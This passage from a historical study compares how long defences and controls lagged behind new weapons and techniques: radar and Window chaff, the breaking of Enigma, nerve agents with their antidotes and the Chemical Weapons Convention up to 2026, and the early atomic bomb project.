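| United States | 1930 | First naval sets delivered in May 1940 | Trained staff and procedures were still missing in December 1941 |
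| Japan | by 1936 | 120 army sets along one coast in 1941 | Army and navy ran separate networks |

Britain and Germany each took about three and a half years to get from a first radar detection to a chain of stations, but they used their chains differently. On the second day of the war, German radar detected British bombers on their way to Wilhelmshaven, but the German fighters were only taking off as the bombers headed home. The fighters did better on 18 December, when only 10 of 24 British bombers returned. Germany had no centralised air defence until February 1944, and controllers without a complete picture sometimes sent up fighters that shot at each other in the dark.

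The German navy made this worse by hiding its excellent early-warning radar from the air force until July 1938. When Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained, the navy told him to invent his own. Some senior airmen were not keen on radar anyway, and Ernst Udet, an air force general, reportedly objected that it would "take all the fun out of flying".

At Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, an American army radar detected the Japanese aircraft at close to its maximum range of 150 miles, and the operators tracked them for almost half an hour. The information centre that should have sent up fighters had two people on duty. The senior one had stood only one previous watch and assumed the aircraft were American bombers.

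Japan started with good science. Yagi Hidetsugu invented an antenna in 1926 that Britain and the United States later used in their airborne radars, but the Japanese military did not realise its value for radar until it captured a British set in Singapore. The army and navy developed incompatible equipment, just as they ran separate atomic projects. No Japanese ship at the Battle of Midway in June 1942 had radar, and lookouts did not see the American dive bombers until the planes were almost overhead.

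Strategy explains part of the contrast. Britain feared bombers most, while Germany and Japan planned to attack and cared less about warning. This explanation is weaker for Japan, since two historians cited in the study think it may be true but can't be demonstrated. German mistakes also helped Chain Home. Göring soon stopped attacking the radar stations, and in September 1940 he switched his attacks from airfields to London, which gave British controllers a single target to defend.

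### Metal strips over Hamburg

The simplest way to blind a radar is to give it too many echoes. A strip of foil about half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects the waves strongly and looks like an aircraft on the screen. Thousands of strips drifting down together hide the real aircraft among them. The British called the strips Window, the Germans called them Düppel, and today they are called chaff.

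The British developed Window in late 1941 and planned to use it in May 1942, but held it back because the Germans could easily copy it and blind British radar in return. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* notes that the Germans had dropped the same idea for the same reason. A wartime German timetable reproduced in *Düppel considerations* covers German work on it from 1941 to 1943.

In late 1942 the RAF received new radars that worked despite the foil, and it began planning to use Window. The chiefs of staff then asked for another delay, in case the Luftwaffe used foil against the landings in Sicily. Winston Churchill approved Window's use on 15 July 1943, and bombers first dropped the strips over Hamburg on 24 July. German searchlights swung wildly, the guns fired blind, and the night fighters lost their guidance.

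The strips most affected the Würzburg, the radar that directed German guns and fighters. The Germans had used it to guide fighters since early 1941, so British bombers faced it without this countermeasure for about two and a half years. The British had the strips for the last twenty months of that period but chose not to use them.

Once the British had used Window, German engineers took about five months to bring a defence into general issue. Foil drifts slowly with the wind while an aircraft flies fast, so their echoes differ in frequency (the Doppler effect). By late 1943 the engineers had two attachments, called Würzlaus and Nürnberg, that let a skilled operator tell an aircraft from foil, and by the end of the year they had fitted them to about 1,500 Würzburgs. Telefunken also developed an airborne radar that the foil did not affect. British losses over Berlin were heavy again by the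 beginning of September, before the attachments were in general use.

Holding Window back may not have been a mistake. If the British had dropped it in 1942, they would have saved some bombers, but the Germans would have started on the same countermeasures a year earlier. Britain also used the delay to build radars that could cope with foil. German leaders forbade even research into foil's properties, for fear that research would lead to use, so their engineers had no answer ready when the British dropped it.

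The Germans also learned from what they shot down. On 2 February 1943 a British bomber carrying H2S, a microwave radar for finding targets through cloud, crashed at Rotterdam. It was only the second mission flown with H2S. The Germans finished a report on the wreckage within weeks and had a copy of the radar ready for testing within six months. By the end of the year they had a receiver, Naxos-Z, that guided night fighters to any bomber with its H2S switched on. German night fighters had their most successful period that winter, using the British bombers' radio signals to find them.

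### How Poland broke Enigma

Enigma was a portable, battery-powered machine for enciphering messages. The German navy adopted it in 1926, the army in 1928 and the air force in 1935, according to Copeland's *Enigma*. When the operator pressed a letter, current ran through a plugboard and three wheels, hit a reflector, came back by another route and lit a different letter. At least one wheel turned with every keystroke, so pressing the same key repeatedly gave different letters. A second machine with the same settings turned the message back into German.

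Everyone on a network used the same list of daily settings, which specified the wheels, their order and the plugboard connections. Capturing a machine was not enough to read its messages, because the number of possible settings was so large. Three wheels can stand in 6 orders and 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions, which makes 105,456 combinations, and six cables on the plugboard multiply that by about 100 billion.

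Poland hired three young mathematicians in 1932, and they were reading German messages from 1933, according to the Foreign Office Historians' *What's the context?* (2019). They exploited a flaw in how operators used the Enigma machine. Each operator chose three letters as the starting position for his message and enciphered them twice at the beginning. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

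Let A be the substitution the machine makes at the first keystroke and D the substitution at the fourth. If the operator types the letter x both times, an eavesdropper hears A(x) and then D(x). Each Enigma substitution is its own inverse, so applying A to A(x) gives x, and applying D to x gives D(x). Applying A and then D therefore turns the first letter heard into the fourth. With enough messages from one day, the eavesdropper can work out this combined substitution for the whole alphabet without knowing x.

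Following this combined substitution from letter to letter eventually leads back to the first letter, as in B → K → T → B. The plugboard changes which letters appear in these cycles but not their lengths. The Poles could therefore ignore the 100 billion plugboard arrangements at first and search the 105,456 wheel settings for the one that gave cycles of the right lengths. Marian Rejewski, who found the method, describes the machines they built for it in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*.

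Germany changed its Enigma procedures in September 1938. The Poles responded with sheets of perforated paper and an electromechanical "bomb" that searched for settings automatically, according to *Enigma decryption*. In December the Germans increased the choice of wheels from three to five, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from 6 to 60.

Seven months later, with war approaching, the Poles revealed to British and French codebreakers the methods they had withheld from them in January. They met in the Pyry Forest near Warsaw on 26 July 1939 (other accounts give 25 to 27 July). Gordon Welchman recalls in *The Birth of Ultra* that his colleague Alan Turing was already working on Enigma by then. But Weierud and Zabell (2019) write in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* that the British still needed the Poles to explain the army version.

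### The bombe and the fourth wheel

The British machine, the bombe, worked from a crib instead of the repeated letters. A crib was a guess at part of the original text, such as a standard phrase in a weather report. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so the codebreakers could rule out any placement of the crib that lined up a letter with the same letter in the enciphered message. The bombe then ran through the wheel positions and tested whether each could turn the crib into the enciphered text. A wrong position usually led to a contradiction, such as the plugboard connecting A to both C and F. Welchman added a circuit that used the fact that if A was plugged to C, then C was plugged to A. This exposed many more contradictions, so the machine produced fewer false results.

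According to Chaisson, the engineer Harold Keen had turned these designs into a working machine by August 1940, about a year after the Polish handover. By 1942 the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park was deciphering about 39,000 Enigma messages a month.

The most important gap in 1942 was in the Atlantic, where the U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth wheel on 1 February. The new wheel did not turn during a message, so it multiplied the number of starting positions by only 26, but that was more than the existing bombes could handle. For about ten months the British could read hardly any of these messages. They began reading them again in December with the help of a codebook that British sailors had taken from a sinking U-boat.

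Copeland cites an estimate by the official historian Harry Hinsley that breaking Enigma shortened the war in Europe by about two years. Hinsley assumed that without the codebreakers the U-boats would have dominated the Atlantic and delayed the Normandy landings until 1946. The ten-month gap gives some idea of the effect of losing the messages, but the Allies also had fewer escorts, aircraft and modern radars in 1942 than a year later, so the gap cannot confirm a figure as large as two years.

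### What the Germans knew

In late 1939 German codebreakers obtained definite proof, including deciphered German messages, that Poland had read Enigma for several years before the war, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study from the archives of the US National Security Agency. The Germans responded in 1940 by tightening the procedure for the starting letters and increasing the number of plugboard cables from six to ten. The extra cables multiplied the possible plugboard arrangements by about 1,500, but the bombe still solved the messages.

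The Germans did not know how the Poles had done it. The Polish officers they questioned were too senior to know the details, and the Germans either failed to capture the young mathematicians or did not question them. An officer in the German army's cipher service kept the captured documents from his counterpart at the armed forces command because the two disliked each other. German analysts noticed that enciphering the starting letters twice was a weakness, but they thought an enemy would need a special machine or a huge punch-card operation to exploit it, and doubted that Poland could have managed either.

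Much stronger warnings came in 1943. Allied forces appeared at every U-boat rendezvous between 3 and 11 August, and a German agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to the submarines. The German navy preferred to blame radar and treason. The U.S. Navy's *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a wartime history based on intercepted messages, also finds that German commanders repeatedly told U-boat crews that advances in Allied radar were to blame for the losses.

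That explanation was wrong but reasonable. Radar on Allied aircraft was finding submarines, and the Allies often sent an aircraft to pretend to discover a target before they attacked it. Deciphered messages also did not always lead to an attack. American analysts counted 48 major U-boat rendezvous between September 1943 and March 1944, and the submarines reported enemy forces at 21 of them. Japan had made a similar mistake in 1941, when its navy attributed a British night victory over the Italian fleet to radar alone, unaware that codebreakers had reported the Italians leaving port.

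In March 1944 the Allies sank a German supply ship in the Indian Ocean, a month after sinking another. A U-boat captain who saw it sink reported, "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised." Within two days the German navy was sending out emergency Enigma settings based on the names of crew members, which only particular commanders could work out. These settings gave no protection against the bombes, though they would have helped if the Allies had captured a list of settings or bribed an officer. An investigation that spring concluded that the Allies could have located the ships by tracking their radio transmissions.

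Defenders cannot begin a countermeasure until they suspect an attack, and Enigma shows that suspicion alone does not lead them to the right countermeasure. Window was visible on every German radar screen on its first night, and German engineers had the wreckage of an H2S set within days of its first use. The Germans knew that someone had once read their Enigma messages, but they were wrong about how, and most of them did not believe it was still happening. Meyer uses the case to question the Allied secrecy rule that a codebreaking success would end if the enemy learned anything about it.

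The Allies acted more decisively when they had proof that the enemy was reading their codes. In 1943, U.S. Navy codebreakers established that Germany was reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the Allies used for convoys, and the British navy reluctantly changed its codes. The British army replaced all its systems after it captured a German listening unit in North Africa in 1942 and learned what the unit could read.

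The evidence conflicts on how much the Germans suspected by the end of the war. Meyer cites a 1944 army war diary that discusses attacks on Enigma with "mechanical cryptanalytic aids", and naval papers conceding that the enemy had probably read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943. But the U.S. Navy found no sign in German naval messages, up to the surrender, that anyone thought codebreaking possible, and senior German cryptographers told interrogators the same after the war. The captured papers are the better evidence, because the cryptographers had reputations to protect and intercepted messages would not have included internal studies.

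The way Germany organised its codebreaking made it hard to follow up such doubts. Weierud and Zabell count six separate agencies. The army refused to let its own experts test their methods on real German messages. When those experts warned in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, the signals staff replied that Germany had so far won all its battles with them.

When the German navy finally asked Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein to attack Enigma, he succeeded within six months. He began in July 1944 with no knowledge of the machine and a staff of two officers and ten men, and he developed a method that needed a crib of only 25 letters (Meyer says 50). The navy ordered changes to the wheels, but they came too late to matter.

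The cipher designer Fritz Menzer had already devised a better Enigma wheel, with adjustable notches that would have made the wheels turn much less predictably. The manufacturer was ready to produce it in February 1943, but the military put off the decision because it still considered Enigma secure. It eventually ordered 12,000 of the wheels, and the factory had nearly finished them when the war ended in May 1945, twelve years after Poland began reading the messages.

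## Nerve agents, their antidotes and their ban, 1932 to 2026

Nerve agents are poisons that keep the body from switching off nerve signals, and they can kill within minutes. A German chemist found the first one in December 1936 while looking for insecticides, and by 1942 Germany was filling shells with it. The Allies did not learn about it until 1945, so for about three years they had no antidote to a weapon Germany already had.

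### From insecticide to weapon

Chemists had been making compounds related to nerve agents since 1854 without realising that they were dangerous. One chemist tasted an early example and was unharmed, according to Sidell's *Nerve Agents*, a 1990s chapter in a US Army medical textbook. The discovery therefore dates from 1932, when Willy Lange and Gerda von Krueger reported that the vapour of two such compounds had poisoned them.

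The German chemical company I.G. Farben soon became interested in these compounds as insecticides and put the chemist Gerhard Schrader in charge of the research. On 23 December 1936 Schrader made the substance later named tabun. *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors* (Meyer and Thippeswamy, 2025) reports that a spilled drop gave him narrowed pupils, a headache and difficulty breathing.

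A German ordinance of 1935 obliged the company to report the accident to the war ministry. Lockwood, who has written a book on insects in warfare, says the rule applied to every invention with military potential. The army summoned Schrader to Berlin, where a tiny dose of tabun on the skin of a dog or a monkey killed it within 15 minutes, while phosgene and mustard gas took hours to kill. Tabun also had almost no smell and could enter the body through the skin as well as the lungs.

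Recognition therefore came soon after the accident, whereas the findings of 1932 had led to no weapon in four years. The reporting rule probably explains part of the difference, because it brought a failed insecticide to the attention of people who wanted a poison. The army was also looking harder by then. According to *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz, 2017), the Nazis made chemical weapons a high priority after they took power in 1933, and three army research centres eventually employed more than 1,000 people.

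In 1938 Schrader discovered sarin, which army tests found to be ten times as toxic as tabun. The Germans built a large factory at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, where they made tabun and filled shells with it from 1942. They forced concentration camp prisoners to do some of the most dangerous work with too little protection. Accidents were frequent, and some killed German workers too.

By the end of the war, Germany had made between 10,000 and 30,000 tons of tabun and smaller amounts of sarin. Estimates may vary so widely because German agencies and companies systematically destroyed their records from the autumn of 1944. A third agent, soman, dates from 1944, too late for large-scale production.

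VX also came from industry. A British company first made it in the early 1950s while researching pesticides, and Britain gave it to the United States for military development. Meyer and Thippeswamy describe the group of agents that includes VX as roughly ten times as toxic as the German agents.

| Agent | First made | In production as a weapon | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabun | December 1936 | 1942, Germany | 5 to 6 |
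| Sarin | 1938 | by 1945, Germany | up to 7 |
| VX | early 1950s | early 1960s, United States | about 10 |

Counting from 1932, tabun took about ten years to become a weapon. VX took longer than tabun to go from laboratory to production, even though the Americans already knew how to manufacture a nerve agent. They had been making sarin since the early 1950s, so they probably had less reason to hurry.

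### A stockpile that Germany did not use

Germany never used its nerve agents in battle, and Sidell calls the reason "a matter of conjecture". One explanation is tactical. In an interview with Nachrichten aus der Chemie (2015), Schmaltz says gas made little sense in the fast German attacks at the start of the war, because the army would have had to advance over contaminated ground. This helps explain why Germany did not use mustard gas in 1939 and 1940, but it explains little about tabun, which was not in production until 1942, shortly before the German army began its long retreat.

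Another explanation is fear of retaliation. The main evidence comes from Otto Ambros, an I.G. Farben director who had helped to develop sarin, and who testified to the Nuremberg Military Tribunal about a meeting with Hitler on 15 May 1943. Ambros said he told Hitler that Germany was making less than half of what the general staff wanted of most gases, and that countries with more raw materials might be able to make more mustard gas. By his account, Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun.

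Ambros said he disagreed and told Hitler that information about tabun had been public since 1902 and that sarin appeared in patents. He warned that if Germany used these gases, other countries would soon make them in much larger quantities. He testified that Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann still favoured gas, and that the proposal came up again in August 1944. Ambros said that he and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, opposed it.

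Ambros was a defendant when he said this, so he had good reason to portray himself as having prevented gas warfare. According to one passage in the trial record, he "may be credited" with helping to dissuade Hitler. But his claim about tabun seems to have been false. The chemist Frank Dinan, whose argument Guttman reports, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. He also says the German patent was secret, and concludes that Ambros deliberately misled Hitler. Ambros could instead have been mistaken, or could have embellished the story after the war.

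Even if Hitler believed that only Germany had tabun, he could still have expected to lose a gas war. The Allies had plenty of mustard gas, and by 1943 they could bomb German cities far more heavily than Germany could bomb theirs. This threat of retaliation explains his decision not to use tabun better than the popular theory that he disliked gas because he had been gassed in 1918. There is little evidence for that theory, and his government was murdering people with gas on an enormous scale.

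Nerve agents were first used in war about four decades after they were ready, when Iraq attacked Iranian soldiers and civilians with tabun and sarin during the war of 1980 to 1988. By the 1990s, groups other than states could also carry out attacks. A Japanese cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing twelve. More than 5,500 people sought medical care after the Tokyo attack, though about 4,000 of them showed no effects of sarin.

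### How nerve agents work and what atropine does

A nerve signals to a muscle or gland by releasing a chemical called acetylcholine. Normally an enzyme, acetylcholinesterase, breaks the acetylcholine down almost at once, which ends the signal. A nerve agent attaches to the working part of the enzyme and disables it. Acetylcholine then builds up, and the muscles and glands keep receiving the signal.

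The victim's pupils shrink, the airways tighten and fill with mucus, and the muscles twitch and then weaken. Seizures may follow. After a severe exposure, breathing stops within several minutes because the muscles fail, the airways are blocked and the brain no longer drives breathing properly.

The idea behind the antidote is older than nerve agents. People in West Africa had long used the Calabar bean as a poison in witchcraft trials, and in 1864 chemists isolated its active ingredient, which temporarily blocks the same enzyme that nerve agents do. Nineteenth-century researchers also learned that a drug that blocks acetylcholine's effects counteracts this poison.

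Atropine is one of these blocking drugs. It occupies the acetylcholine receptors in the glands and airways, so the excess acetylcholine has less effect there. The airways open and the mucus dries up. But atropine does not restore the disabled enzyme or act on the receptors of the muscles that move the body and chest, so a patient whose breathing muscles have failed may still need a ventilator. Only a little atropine reaches the brain, and Sidell thinks it is unclear whether the drug controls convulsions in people.

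Atropine also has side effects in people who have not been exposed to a nerve agent. In one trial, 35 healthy soldiers took a standard military dose and set out on a march of nearly two hours in warm weather. Atropine reduces sweating, and more than half of them became ill or overheated and had to stop. All 35 completed the same march on another day without the drug. A false alarm that led soldiers to take atropine could therefore put many of them out of action.

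### What the Allies did not know

Near the end of the Second World War, British and American troops at Raubkammer, a German testing ground, captured munitions containing a substance their scientists did not recognise. In one weekend, a small British team worked out how the substance, tabun, acted and showed that atropine counteracted it, even though leaking vapour had narrowed the scientists' pupils.

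The Germans already knew about atropine. Eyewitnesses at Dyhernfurth described its use in emergencies. Schmaltz cites Tadeusz Karol, a prisoner whom the Germans sent into the filling station without protective equipment to check for contamination. He collapsed, and an injection of atropine saved his life. Sidell writes that the Germans also tested nerve agents on camp prisoners, partly to develop antidotes. Schmaltz finds no evidence of such controlled experiments at Dyhernfurth, but it is hard to be certain because records were destroyed.

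Allied scientists had come close to discovering nerve agents themselves. In 1941 the British chemist Bernard Saunders described a weaker member of the same chemical family, which the Allies studied but decided not to use as a weapon. They therefore knew that such compounds were poisonous, but not that Germany had found much stronger ones and was putting them into shells. Atropine already existed as a drug, but without that knowledge the Allies had no reason to supply it to whole armies as an antidote to gas.

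Western armies made atropine their standard antidote in the late 1940s. That gives a countermeasure lag of about 15 to 17 years from 1932, and an undefended period of roughly five to seven years from 1942. The Allies spent about three of those years unaware of the weapon and most of the rest choosing a treatment and a dose, while the laboratory work took only a weekend. The undefended period may have been somewhat longer, because armies may not have issued atropine generally until after they chose it.

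Nerve agents remained a threat after Germany's defeat. Soviet troops captured the Dyhernfurth factory, dismantled it and took it to the Soviet Union along with key staff. Production began there in 1946, before the late-1940s decision on atropine.

British troops had hoods 45 days after the first large chlorine attack in 1915. Nobody knows how quickly the Allies would have responded to a tabun attack in 1943. The weekend's work suggests that they would have found a drug quickly, but they would still have needed to make and distribute it and to protect soldiers' skin. Modern masks keep out nerve agent vapour for days, but they do not protect the rest of the body from liquid agent.

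### Pralidoxime and its limits

The next improvement was a drug that could free the enzyme. In 1951 the biochemist Irwin Wilson, at Columbia University, showed that a simple chemical could remove the poison from the enzyme, but too slowly to help a patient. In 1955 Wilson and the chemist Sara Ginsburg reported pralidoxime, which by Wilson's account reacts a million times faster. Pralidoxime binds the agent and pulls it off the enzyme, which can then break down acetylcholine again.

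Ginsburg had a personal link to the 1932 discovery. *The history of cholinesterase reactivation* (Petroianu, 2012) reports that she worked in Lange's laboratory in Germany and became friends with von Krueger before she fled the Nazis. British government scientists also reported on this type of drug in 1955, and Petroianu concludes that military secrecy makes it impossible to say who made pralidoxime first.

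Pralidoxime has to reach the enzyme in time. After a nerve agent attaches, the bond gradually changes in a process called ageing, and the drug can no longer break it. If half of the affected enzyme ages in a time h, the share that pralidoxime can still rescue after a time t is

share = (1/2)^(t/h)

With soman, half of the inhibited enzyme becomes untreatable in about two minutes, so only about 3% is still treatable after ten minutes. With sarin, the half-life is about five hours, which leaves 87% treatable after an hour. With VX, very little of the enzyme becomes untreatable in the first two days. A drug that is useful against one nerve agent can therefore be nearly useless against another.

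Pralidoxime works best on the muscles that move the body, where atropine does nothing, but has little effect on the glands and airways, where atropine works well, so doctors give both. Neither drug solves the problem in the brain, because both have difficulty reaching it.

It is hard to know how much pralidoxime helps people, because researchers cannot give volunteers a deadly dose of nerve agent. In rabbits poisoned with sarin, the two drugs together raised the lethal dose by a factor of 25 to 90, depending on the dose of pralidoxime. In rats the factor was only 1.6 to 4.2. The two studies gave the drugs in different ways, so the gap is not entirely due to species, but it shows that one animal result can prove only a little. Petroianu calls clinical experience with pralidoxime "far from satisfactory".

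Armies later added drugs against seizures. During the Gulf War of 1991, the United States issued its troops injectors of one such drug, diazepam. Each soldier carried one for a comrade to give him, because anyone well enough to inject himself did not need it. Even prompt treatment may not prevent lasting harm. Meyer and Thippeswamy cite a follow-up study that found abnormal, epilepsy-like brain activity in survivors of the Tokyo attack five years later.

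Soldiers can also take pyridostigmine before an attack. The drug blocks some of the enzyme for a few hours, so a nerve agent cannot attach permanently to that part. This gives partial protection, but only to soldiers who know when to expect an attack. Some reports linked pyridostigmine to a higher risk of chronic illness among Gulf War veterans. Those soldiers may also have encountered sarin from a demolished Iraqi bunker, pesticides and smoke from oil fires, so the drug's effect is difficult to isolate.

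### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol, in force since 1928, covered the use of nerve agents but not their possession, so the control lag for use is about minus four years from the discovery of 1932. In 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. It entered into force in 1997, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The control lag for possession is therefore about 65 years from the discovery, or 60 from Schrader's accident.

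The convention covers any chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even a new one. Its schedules list the chemicals that need particular declarations and inspections. A ban based only on a list would be easy to avoid. Before the convention, Iraq reportedly switched from one nerve agent to another when an embargo cut off ingredients for the first.

Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents by the end of the Cold War, and Meyer and Thippeswamy describe them as deadlier than VX. Governments did not add them to the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest schedule until 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The convention already prohibited its members from using them as weapons, so only the listing was delayed by decades.

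The convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons by August 2025, and the United States had destroyed the last of those stocks in July 2023. But inspectors can verify destruction most easily when a government admits to having the weapons. In October 2025 the OPCW's director-general expressed concern about the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025).

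A government can join the convention and still evade it, as Syria did. A sarin attack in Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people in 2013, and Syria joined that year. Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014. But President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons. According to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), his forces attacked civilians in Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017. The OPCW could never confirm that his government's declaration was complete.

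Inspectors got much further after Assad lost power in December 2024. The new government arranged 32 visits for them and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The weapons had stayed hidden for more than twelve years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the change of government did more to reveal them than the inspection rules had.

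The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). This was the first destruction of chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, Shatta reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

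The search for Syria's remaining chemical weapons is unfinished. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration. Israeli air strikes had made the remaining weapons harder to trace, and the inspectors had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. Koblentz warned in October that the remaining work was at risk because the United States had stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

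## From fission to the atomic bomb, 1938 to 1945

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a discovery that quickly became a weapon. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, just before Christmas 1938. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima on 6 August. The weapon lag was about six years and seven months, compared with about ten years for tabun and 53 for radar.

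Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. After fission was discovered in 1938, the US government took almost three years to decide that it wanted a bomb. Most of the money and labour then went into building factories.

### Fission before anyone understood it

In 1934 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in Italy, began bombarding one element after another with neutrons, the uncharged particles in the atomic nucleus. When he bombarded uranium, the heaviest element then known, he produced new radioactive substances. Some scientists thought these were elements heavier than uranium, while others noticed that they behaved like lighter ones. Fermi was unsure, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling 2010). The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the uranium nucleus had broken apart, but she offered no proof and few people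 took notice. In 1938 Fermi won a Nobel Prize, partly for discovering elements he had not actually made.

In Berlin that December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one of the substances was barium, whose nucleus is only a little over half the size of uranium's. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

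In fission, a neutron enters a uranium nucleus and splits it into two large pieces. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron, and the missing mass m becomes energy according to Einstein's equation, E = mc². The speed of light, c, is so large that a tiny loss of mass releases a great deal of energy. Most fission in natural uranium comes from uranium-235, an isotope, or form, that makes up only 0.7% of the metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and almost the same weight, so separating the two is extremely laborious.

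Fission also releases about two new neutrons, and these can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes k more on average, the number of fissions after n steps is

kⁿ

The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1 (as in a nuclear reactor), and grows if k is above 1. At k = 2, the number passes 100 billion billion after 67 steps.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone knew about fission. He had been annoyed to read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard had also read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic weapons, so he saw the danger at once. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British navy in 1936 to keep it secret. But his experiments did not find an element that would sustain the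 reaction.

Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction before he knew of a reaction that could sustain one, and Fermi had split uranium without realizing it. Once news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible, according to the philosopher Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

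Fermi's 1934 experiments do not count as the discovery of fission because he misunderstood them, but counting from them would make the lag to the bomb about eleven years. The four-year delay mattered because, had Fermi recognised fission in 1934, governments would have learned of it in peacetime, five years before the war that made them willing to pay for a bomb.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

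By 1939 Szilard was in New York and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot-Curie, proposing that British, French and American physicists discuss chain reactions privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Fermi, who had also moved to New York, both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant taking precautions in case one was possible.

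In March, Szilard, Fermi and the French team each confirmed that fission releases about two neutrons. Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller opposed publication. Fermi favoured it but agreed to follow the majority. Joliot-Curie refused to withhold publication, and the agreement largely collapsed, according to the Department of Energy. His team published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, calls the campaign "a concerted attempt" to restrict what others knew, but it could work only if every leading group took part.

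The German government began to act within days of the second French article. Two German scientists wrote to the War Office on 24 April about using fission in a weapon. On 29 April, participants at a meeting called through the education ministry agreed to set up a research programme and ban uranium exports. The French articles probably encouraged these steps, though Hahn's publication had already alerted German physicists. By the end of the year, scientists around the world had published more than a hundred papers on fission.

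Szilard later had more success. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor, and in May 1940 he persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on making what became known as plutonium. Plutonium can also fuel a bomb and is easier to obtain, because ordinary chemistry can separate it from uranium. In June 1940 the US government began blocking publications on uranium research.

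It is hard to tell how much this secrecy delayed Germany. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and Ord thinks Fermi's figures would probably have corrected them. But Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who saw that the names of well-known American physicists had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

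### Three years of small commitments

Ord divides the American effort into three phases: about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment costing about $15 million, and three years of major commitment costing about $1.8 billion. The first phase lasted closer to nine months by his own dates, from January to October 1939.

It ended when an adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt brought him a letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein had written about the possibility of a bomb. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. Its other official members were an army colonel and a navy commander, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The committee met on 21 October and by February 1940 had obtained $6,000 for research.

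At that point most physicists thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. One of Joliot-Curie's colleagues had published an estimate of 44 tons in 1939. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only "a pound or two". They had time for this partly because British officials considered them security risks and kept them out of radar research. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* compared the explosion to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite and predicted that it would probably destroy the centre of a big city. Frisch and Peierls thought no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

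Mark Oliphant, a colleague of Frisch and Peierls, passed their memorandum to Henry Tizard, whose committee had launched British radar. Tizard had a new committee set up, later codenamed MAUD, which first met in April 1940. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the committee barred the two men from membership because they were refugees, though they served as consultants. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was practicable, could be ready in about two years and deserved the highest priority.

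The British sent these findings to Washington and heard nothing. When Oliphant visited in August 1941 to work on radar, he found that Briggs had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant was "amazed and distressed", according to the Office of Net Assessment. He urged the committee to concentrate on a bomb instead of submarine engines, and told several leading scientists the same, including Ernest Lawrence of the University of California, who was already pressing for a faster programme.

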